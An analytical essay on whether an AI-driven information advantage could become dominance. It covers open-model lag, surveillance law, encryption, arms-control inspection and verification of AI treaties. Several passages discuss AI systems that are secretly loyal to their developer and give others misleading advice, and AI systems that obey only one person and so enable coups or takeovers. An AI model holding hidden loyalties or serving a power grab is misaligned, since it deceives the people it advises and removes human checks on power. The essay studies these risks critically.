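Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no company or government can easily cut off a user who already has one. Customers can use closed models only through the developer. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that from January 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, 29 May). The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

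Other measurements of the gap vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in the skills most useful for breaking into computers. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar public tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

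At today's pace of AI progress, even an eight-month lead would leave little time to turn better models into dominance, because building drones or persuading allies takes years. But if AI progress became ten times faster, a rival four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's rate. Forethought notes that developers also use their models internally for months before releasing them, while measurements of the gap generally start from the release. If the leading developer used its model internally for two months before release, a measured lag of four months would really be six.

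Open models also need computing power to run. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that Kimi K3 is too large to run realistically on a user's own machine. A small country could download it but have only enough computing power to run a few thousand copies, while a large company ran the millions that Amodei's "country of geniuses" depends on.

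But a slightly weaker model may be enough for ordinary purposes. The same report cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese models' share of business use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most businesses to switch models, so the share among all businesses may be lower.

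The leading closed models are also close in capability. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, roughly half the gap between open and closed models. All four companies are American, and the US government could restrict several of them at once. The third premise therefore looks stronger if the holder is the US government than if it is any one company.

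### States, AI companies and data platforms

The possible holders have different parts of what they would need.

| Possible holder | What it can learn about others | Access to AI | Ways to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Secret intelligence, police and tax records, data it buys or demands | Buys models, restricts them or builds its own | Army, police, courts, sanctions |
| AI company | What users tell its models | Newest models, before anyone else | Changes or withdraws its products |
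| Data platform | Customers' purchases, payments, searches or contacts | Rents models or builds them | Prices, rankings, access to customers |

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a large surveillance system. His second concern is democracies with strong AI, whose safeguards depend on abuses needing many people's cooperation. His third is other undemocratic countries that host large data centres and might seize them. His fourth is AI companies, though he calls it "somewhat awkward" to include companies like his own. His company would also benefit if governments followed his advice to deny China advanced chips and supply democratic armies with AI, which is a reason for some caution about his ranking.

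He is probably right to put states first. A state can order a company to hand over data, as the US Treasury did with SWIFT, or tell it who may use its models. An AI company has no comparable power over a state. It can refuse to supply a state, as Anthropic did, but the state can exclude it from contracts and look for another supplier.

Data platforms are missing from Amodei's list of candidates. Most have data on only one part of people's lives. Amazon, for example, has records of what its sellers ship but little information about their governments' plans. A platform that also builds leading models, such as Google, is a more serious candidate because it already has both the records and the means to analyze them. It still has no army and can hardly make foreign governments obey it. It would most likely gain lasting leverage over customers and competitors.

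States could also combine with companies. Forethought describes a government that merges AI development into one project for security reasons. The merger would create a single holder, although the government's aim was to stop anyone else from becoming one. In this scenario, the project's leader gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him.

Amodei adds that AI could entrench autocracy even if nobody dominated the world. Several powers with equally good AI might be unable to conquer one another, but each could control its own citizens, who would have no comparable AI.

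### When a lead grows

A lead brings dominance only if it lasts long enough to become decisive. Amodei fears that a lead could reinforce itself, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Forethought adds that a leader could use its gains to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their projects.

A simple model shows what this requires. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its two rates. Let L be the size of the lead, r the share that reinvestment adds each quarter, and c the share that rivals close each quarter by catching up. Next quarter's lead is then

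L × (1 + r − c).

The lead grows only if the return, r, is larger than the catch-up rate, c. If the return is 10% and the catch-up rate is 25%, the lead shrinks by 15% a quarter. It is about half its original size after a year, and most of it is gone within two years, even though the holder reinvests successfully. If the return is 30% instead, the lead grows by 5% a quarter and is about a fifth larger after a year.

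The return may also change with the size of the lead. In the table, the lead starts at 100 and rivals close 25% of it each quarter. In the last two rows, the return starts at 30% and changes by one percentage point for every 10 points the lead gains.

| Quarterly return | Lead after one year | Lead after two years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 27 | Disappears |
| 30% | 122 | 148 | Keeps growing |
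| 30%, falling as the lead grows | 118 | 131 | Levels off at 150 |
| 30%, rising as the lead grows | 125 | 178 | Grows faster and faster |

Trading on private information resembles the third row. The pepper merchant in Kyle's market could not keep reinvesting her profits in trades on the same secret, because her own orders moved the price. Amodei's self-improving AI corresponds to the fourth row, where a lead that starts above 50 grows and one that starts below 50 shrinks, so a small difference at the start could decide the outcome.

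The lag of open models roughly indicates whether the lead in AI is growing or shrinking. If the frontier advances at a steady pace and rivals stay about four months behind, the lead is constant, which means the return and the catch-up rate are about equal. Measurements from 2026 don't show a clear trend in either direction.

A leader can also slow its rivals down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers may soon trail by up to nine months. The United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies have tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. In the illustration, a leader with a 20% return loses about a fifth of its lead in a year if rivals close 25% of the gap each quarter, but gains about a fifth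 if it can hold them to 15%.

Leaders also sometimes slow themselves down. OpenAI scrapped one version of its Astra model in September and briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after it cut their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the theoretical model discussed here, a leader that stopped for three months while its rivals continued would lose three months of its lead.

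### Hiding and fighting back

The fifth premise is hard to defend in its absolute form. Netting can hide missile launchers, decoys can fool several sensors at once, and Russia got around jamming by using fibre-optic cables. Amodei replies that defences will work only for those who have comparably powerful AI. This is plausible for computer networks, where an attacker can search for flaws very quickly, but it seems wrong for tunnels and nets, which stop a camera from seeing a lorry however good the software is.

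Even in cybersecurity, a weaker model can sometimes be good enough. When the AI company Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as @IT reports. The incident is little evidence of how an open model would do against the best possible attack, but it shows that being allowed to use a model can matter more to a defender than a few months' difference in capability.

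Amodei also worries that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by finding submarines, influencing the people who operate nuclear weapons or disabling the satellites that detect launches. His more original suggestion is that a country could take over others gradually, through surveillance and propaganda alone, so that there is never a clear moment when nuclear retaliation would make sense.

The longer a takeover took, the more time the targets would have to notice, copy the holder's AI and form alliances. If they caught up at a rate of 25% a quarter, the holder would need a high return for years and would have to keep them from understanding why they were losing.

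### Warnings before Pearl Harbor and 7 October

A holder can have the right information and still fail to act on it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of this failure. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in different parts of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers, who were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, translated the request in October, but nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii.

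Wohlstetter argued that the officials had plenty of relevant evidence, or "signals", but could not pick it out from the "noise" of irrelevant and misleading reports. Tokyo was asking about many other ports as well. In late November Washington warned its commanders of war, but the navy's message named Southeast Asian targets. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could protect them, which made them easy for Japanese pilots to bomb.

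AI could help with part of this problem. A model could process every intercepted message within minutes and flag the one request that described Pearl Harbor in unusual detail. It would also flag unusual details in messages about Panama or Manila, and someone would have to decide how seriously to take each one.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that the people who use intelligence cause the worst failures more often than the people who collect it. Reforms don't remove the problem, because guarding against one mistake makes another more likely. Suppose a surprise attack would do a country fifty times as much harm as mobilising its army. It should mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 2%. But at a 2% chance, 49 out of 50 mobilisations would be unnecessary, and leaders may stop listening to warnings before the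 one that is right. Israel mobilised in the spring of 1973 and no attack came, but Egypt and Syria surprised it that October.

Fifty years later, Israel had far better sensors than Hamas and a copy of its attack plan. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the plan ran to about 40 pages and that Israeli officials had obtained it more than a year before the attack. It described rocket fire, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Officers thought Hamas could not carry it out, and a colonel dismissed an analyst's warning that Hamas was practising it. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked much as the plan described and killed about 1,200 people.

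These failures suggest that a holder won't reliably use its knowledge, but they are weaker evidence against eventual dominance, because a strong holder can survive being surprised. The United States recovered from Pearl Harbor and defeated Japan. Israel kept its overwhelming military superiority over Hamas. A holder with little strength to spare might not recover from such a mistake.

### Prediction without judgement

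Avi Goldfarb, the economist who doubted that AI would centralise business decisions, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a related argument about war in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easy, which raises the value of the good data and judgement that people need to use with it. By judgement they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

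An army can usually give AI thousands of past cases and a clear goal for a routine task such as forecasting when lorries will need new parts. It has neither for a question such as whether to risk a wider war to save an ally. Similarly, in the earlier example of the two scouts, which one was worth having depended on how much the general cared about losing his capital. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect opponents to attack the data and exploit disagreements about goals, so they think AI makes human decisions in war more important.

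They were writing about predictive systems, before AI could conduct long investigations or draft a strategy. Amodei's virtual Bismarck could also ask a leader about his priorities, point out where they conflict and propose a plan. That would weaken the objection, but the advice would still help only if the leader followed it. Kaiser Wilhelm II forced the real Bismarck out of office in 1890 and let Bismarck's treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia was allied with France.

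Forethought's argument is stronger on the other half of acting, getting people to obey. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. AI systems loyal to one person would not refuse, and a coup might need control of only a small part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have been enough in the past. If armies deployed such systems widely, a ruler who knew where his opponents were would need far fewer people's cooperation to arrest them. Armies still rely on human soldiers, so this part of the sixth premise remains a forecast.

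The same technology could also harm the ruler. Forethought warns that an AI system secretly loyal to its developer could give everyone else misleading advice. A leader with a virtual Bismarck would then face the same problem as the general whose spy the enemy might have recruited. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially for anyone whose AI is weaker than the developer's, so the leader would struggle even to estimate the chance of betrayal.

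## What could keep an information advantage from becoming dominance

The holder of an information advantage may misjudge what it knows, as Israel did before 7 October, but its targets can't count on that. Targets can hide more of what they do, lawmakers can restrict what their own government collects, the public can get some of the same information, and rivals can agree to inspect each other. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some would also protect an actor trying to dominate everyone else.

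### What encryption hides

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can read it. The company carrying the message has no key, so a court order can't make it hand over the text. In October 2026 a US grand jury demanded records from Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Signal could supply only the time someone had created the account and the date it last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net. Apple, by contrast, lists photos, email and device backups among the things a US intelligence court can order it to provide. The drawback is that a company without the keys can't restore access for a user who loses a password.

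Encryption doesn't hide that two people are in contact. Suppose a newspaper publishes a secret report that 2,000 officials had access to, and a messaging service keeps a record of who contacted whom. If only three of those officials exchanged messages with the reporter that week, investigators can cut their list of suspects from 2,000 to three without reading any of the messages.

Encryption also protects people better when more people use it. Suppose a city has 100 dissidents who all use an encrypted app, and the police can see which phones have it. If 100 other people use the app, half its users are dissidents, but if 100,000 others use it, only about one user in 1,000 is. Users with nothing to hide therefore make dissidents harder to identify, but they do the same for criminals.

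An agency can get around encryption by breaking into the phone. It can also store encrypted messages in case it can read them later. If someone turns the mathematical weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December into a working attack, stored messages from years ago could become readable.

### Does AI help the hider or the seeker?

Keeping a project secret requires controlling every trace it leaves, because a rival may need only one to discover it. Suppose a project leaves 20 traces, such as invoices, job advertisements and deliveries, and a rival's analysts have an independent 5% chance of noticing each. They have a 64% chance of noticing at least one. If AI doubles their chance of noticing each trace to 10%, their chance of noticing at least one rises to 88%. The project's owners could reduce that to 41% by leaving only five traces, but they would have to use fewer suppliers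 and hire fewer people, so the project would take longer.

AI can help the hider too. A language model can write a thousand false invoices for almost nothing, while a dummy missile launcher has to be built from metal and moved by lorry. A hider can also run detection software against its own disguise and fix whatever the software finds. Intelligence agencies already do something similar. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* quotes a 2024 statement that the CIA and MI6, then under different chiefs, were training AI to "red team" their own operations, or attack them as an opponent would.

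On balance, AI probably helps the seeker against ordinary people, who leave records everywhere and can't afford decoys. It helps much less against a state that can dig tunnels and move its missiles between them. Concealment therefore protects strong targets better than weak ones, and a state secretly preparing to dominate its rivals would be a strong target.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

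The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant, a judge's permission based on evidence, to get someone's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant, which critics call the data broker loophole.

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security planned to pay Thomson Reuters $125 million for access to its databases of personal information, according to Common Dreams' *Thomson Reuters Slammed for Deal That Gives ICE Access to Private Profiles*. One database, CLEAR, combines addresses, phone records, number plates, social media activity and other data. The department wanted continuous monitoring of "millions of individuals and entities of interest". Thomson Reuters replied that CLEAR doesn't contain the kinds of information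 for which police have traditionally needed a warrant. That may be true of each record, but the campaign groups opposing the deal objected to combining the records, which can reveal far more than each does alone, as the three harmless records did in the merger example.

The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the bill never became law. *Why Arizona needs an end to warrantless mass surveillance*, an opinion article by a campaigner for migrants, cites the House vote as evidence of support from both parties.

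Even the amount of commercial data that US agencies buy is hard to establish. US intelligence agencies published their first report on their purchases in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases as well.

### Section 702 after it expired

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for the American's communications without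 a warrant.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and an approval remains valid even if the law lapses. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calculates that the latest approval lasts until March 2027, so the surveillance can continue for nine months after the law expired. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a quick renewal because he worried that companies might start refusing to cooperate.

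In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the law to 2029, with tighter internal checks on FBI searches, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. By mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include an extension in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 25 campaign groups opposed including it because that would avoid a separate vote on requiring warrants. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their warning that AI is making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data on a large scale.

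The FBI's own figures suggest that outside pressure can change what an agency does. The bureau reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. The number rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which the government called a slight increase.

These counts may leave out some searches. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, describes press reports of a secret court ruling on the agencies' filter tools. Staff had reportedly used these tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The FBI's director says more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules, but an auditor can check only logged searches.

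A warrant requirement would be manageable if the official count is right, since 7,413 searches a year is about 20 a day. At the 2022 rate, there would have been 327 a day. The greater drawback is that judges would refuse some searches that would have turned up something important. An investigator may want to search because he doesn't yet have enough evidence for a warrant. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, but this doesn't show how much comes from searches for Americans.

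In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that these searches need warrants, and the case is now on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. But neither that ruling nor the proposed reform would require a warrant to search a foreigner's messages. US law may stop the US government from using this information against its own citizens but do little to limit its advantage over everyone else.

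### Exemptions in Britain and the EU

British intelligence agencies work under the Investigatory Powers Act, which covers interception, hacking and the use of large datasets. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International concluded that the act "leaves serious gaps" now that agencies can use AI. It also found that exemptions can free the agencies from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group wants Parliament to prohibit some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions. Its account of how the agencies use AI is less certain than its account of the law, because it had to rely on limited public information and on what other countries do.

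Rules on bulk datasets show how AI can make a reasonable law out of date. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, supported lighter rules, with conditions, for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament amended the act in 2024, and Privacy International objected in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the draft guidance was ambiguous and left room for arbitrary decisions. Judging datasets one at a time makes sense while they are hard to combine, but AI is making it easy to combine them.

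The EU's AI Act leaves an even larger gap. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of member states. If police use the same system against ordinary crime, the act covers it, so the EU can regulate a police force's facial recognition while leaving an intelligence agency's to national law. Where national law allows a use, the last check may be a supplier that refuses, as Anthropic did.

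### Giving the public its own analysts

Reporters who lost access to US satellite images during the Iran war could still use European ones, which is a good reason to have several suppliers. But images are of little use without someone to interpret them, and Forethought wants AI to do this kind of work for everyone.

Forethought proposes automated open-source intelligence that would let a reader click on any reported action and see the likely motives behind it. Suppose a minister cancels an inquiry into a building company. The system would compare the news with a database of public records, find that the minister's former adviser now works for the company, and list possible explanations with the evidence for each. Forethought suggests starting with one field, such as geopolitics, and asking experts how they would analyse the news.

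Such a system could easily make suspicions look like findings, because language models are good at inventing plausible motives and public records often can't show which motive is real. The system might also need a lot of computing power, so Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first. Most people would benefit indirectly, through better news reports and search results.

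Holders of private records would still have their advantage, and Forethought warns that such information is often hidden most thoroughly when the public most needs it. The merger example shows how free analysis could even help such a holder. Suppose software purchases and hiring records become public, but only one investor has the flight records. From those alone, she could estimate only a 5% chance that a pair of companies was merging, too low to be worth a bet. Free analysis of the two public records would teach everyone a lot, letting anyone estimate a 29% chance. By adding her flight records, she could reach 67%, and only she would know enough to bet with confidence.

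### Can better public understanding stop a power grab?

Supporters of such tools argue that people who try to seize power often need others to misunderstand what is happening. An elected leader who wants to weaken the courts may need a majority in parliament or a referendum, and people are less likely to vote for the change if they can see it will hurt them. Leaders who dismantle a democracy often restrict free expression early, which suggests they regard an informed public as an obstacle.

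Coups depend on beliefs too. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. Suppose two of the ten army units in a capital support a coup, and the other eight will join if they think a majority already has. If the plotters capture the television station and announce that seven units are with them, the eight may believe it and join, giving the coup a real majority. A trusted public count showing only two units in support would probably end the coup quickly.

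Accurate information wouldn't stop a leader whom the majority really supports. It also wouldn't stop a leader who no longer needed anyone's support, which Forethought fears could result from AI systems that obey only one person. People would have to recognize that danger and act before the systems were in place. Public understanding therefore gives the most protection while soldiers and voters can still withhold their support.

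### The case against spreading powerful AI

Giving people better information is different from giving them AI that can invent weapons. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that spreading such AI widely would be less stable than leaving it with one person or a small group. Past balances of power lasted partly because nobody could create a decisive new weapon overnight. If thousands of people had AI that could do this, or could build still better AI, one of them might use it to destroy the others. Preventing this would take constant surveillance of computers and factories, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that spreading the AI was meant to prevent.

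The essay also claims that absolute, secure power would improve most people's behaviour. In the past, rulers had to fear rivals, listen to flatterers and extract labour from their subjects. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems, and so could be generous while giving up almost nothing. The essay estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome, and a 1–10% chance that absolute power goes to someone truly horrible.

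These figures are guesses, as the essay more or less admits. A commenter called the argument wishful thinking and pointed out that someone who hurts others for a small profit is already a bad person. A single ruler's mistakes would also be very hard to correct, because nobody else would have any power.

The argument about dispersal is stronger than the argument about character, but it depends on how well defences work. Suppose each person with such an AI has a 0.1% chance of ever attempting a catastrophic attack, and every attempt succeeds. With about 50 such people, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 5%, roughly the middle of the essay's range for a horrible ruler. If defences stop 99% of attempts, it takes about 5,000 people to reach the same risk. The 0.1% and the 99% are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real figures. The essay also says that better cryptography might let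 many parties share surveillance, so that no single holder could abuse it.

The essay limits its argument to future AI that could threaten humanity's survival. It says today's open-weight models probably make the world safer, and it favours waiting to build superintelligence until people understand it better. Its objection therefore doesn't apply to public satellite images or tools for analysing the news.

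### Why inspections expose targets

Rivals could also reduce the danger by letting each other see what they are doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for all of them, because the information that proves a state is complying can also help its rival attack it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't make a deal.

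Suppose a country keeps missiles at 20 hidden sites and promises not to add any. Its rival's inspectors pick sites from a coded list, and officials take them there. If the country cheats at two sites, the inspectors have to visit ten to have at least a 75% chance of finding one of them. But every visit reveals a location. If the country needs 12 undiscovered sites to feel safe from attack, it can allow the inspectors only eight visits, which give them a 65% chance of catching it. A rival that insists on 75% will refuse the deal, even if both sides want to stop building missiles.

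The two sides could agree if only large violations mattered, because eight visits would have a 90% chance of catching a country that cheated at four sites. They could also agree if the missiles were easy to move and hide again after each inspection. Admitting inspectors would then be safer, because an old address would be of little use to an attacker.

Coe and Vaynman study Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when it had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let United Nations inspectors check. Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors, partly because he feared that they would help his enemies find and attack him. He had some reason to worry. In 1999, US newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars and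 in the Cold War, so it isn't limited to weak states facing hostile inspectors.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if necessary. Each state should hold back because it expects this response.

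This threat depends on the exposure that Coe and Vaynman treat as a drawback, because a state can't threaten a data centre it can't find. But inspecting an AI project creates a risk that inspecting a missile doesn't, because an inspector who gets too close might copy the project's methods or the model itself.

Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are incomplete signs of progress, because better algorithms can produce large gains without new buildings. Even a clear view of a data centre doesn't show whether its computers are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. A nervous government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The threat of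 attack would also do nothing about an advantage that came from private data instead of a very large model.

### Looking for a data centre under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide computers from a treaty's inspectors by putting them on the seabed. Its example is a cluster equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need 150–200 megawatts, fill 75–100 steel pods and cover 1.7–9 hectares of seabed.

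A heat-sensing satellite would probably miss a computing cluster that releases its heat into the sea. If the cluster released 200 megawatts into water flowing across a front 100 m wide, and the heat mixed through the top 10 m, a current of 0.17 m per second would keep the warming to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually much faster, which would reduce the warming further. The cluster would be harder to hide in a sheltered lake, where the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

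The transformers would also hum, but a floating microphone would have to be within about 5–20 km to hear them. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so an inspector would usually need permission or a covert mission to get that close. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the noise wouldn't prove that a data centre was there. Underwater drones could image the pods with sonar, but a watchful host would probably notice the drones.

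Satellites would have a much better chance of detecting the cluster while the state was building it. Teague and colleagues count only about 60 ships in the world that can lay undersea cables, of which perhaps 20–30 could handle the power cable. Analysts can track these ships by their transponders and use radar images to find any that switch them off. They can also watch the few shipyards that could build the pods. But they might miss a cable laid before the treaty began or under cover of ordinary commercial work.

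Repairs could reveal the cluster later, because ships would have to keep returning to the same patch of sea. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. A state could avoid the repeated trips by installing spare equipment and working around broken parts, but this would cost more and take longer.

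Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide computers underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where lorries could deliver equipment without attracting attention and staff could repair it by hand. These sites might be easier to detect once they were running, but watching cable ships would not reveal them. A treaty would therefore need inspections on land, with all the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

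Inspectors might reduce that exposure by using instruments that reveal only one fact. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing detectors that could examine a nuclear component and show only a green or red light, without revealing its design. A similar device in a data centre might report only whether a training run had passed an agreed size. Each government would have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with the device, and the device could check only the data centres they had declared.
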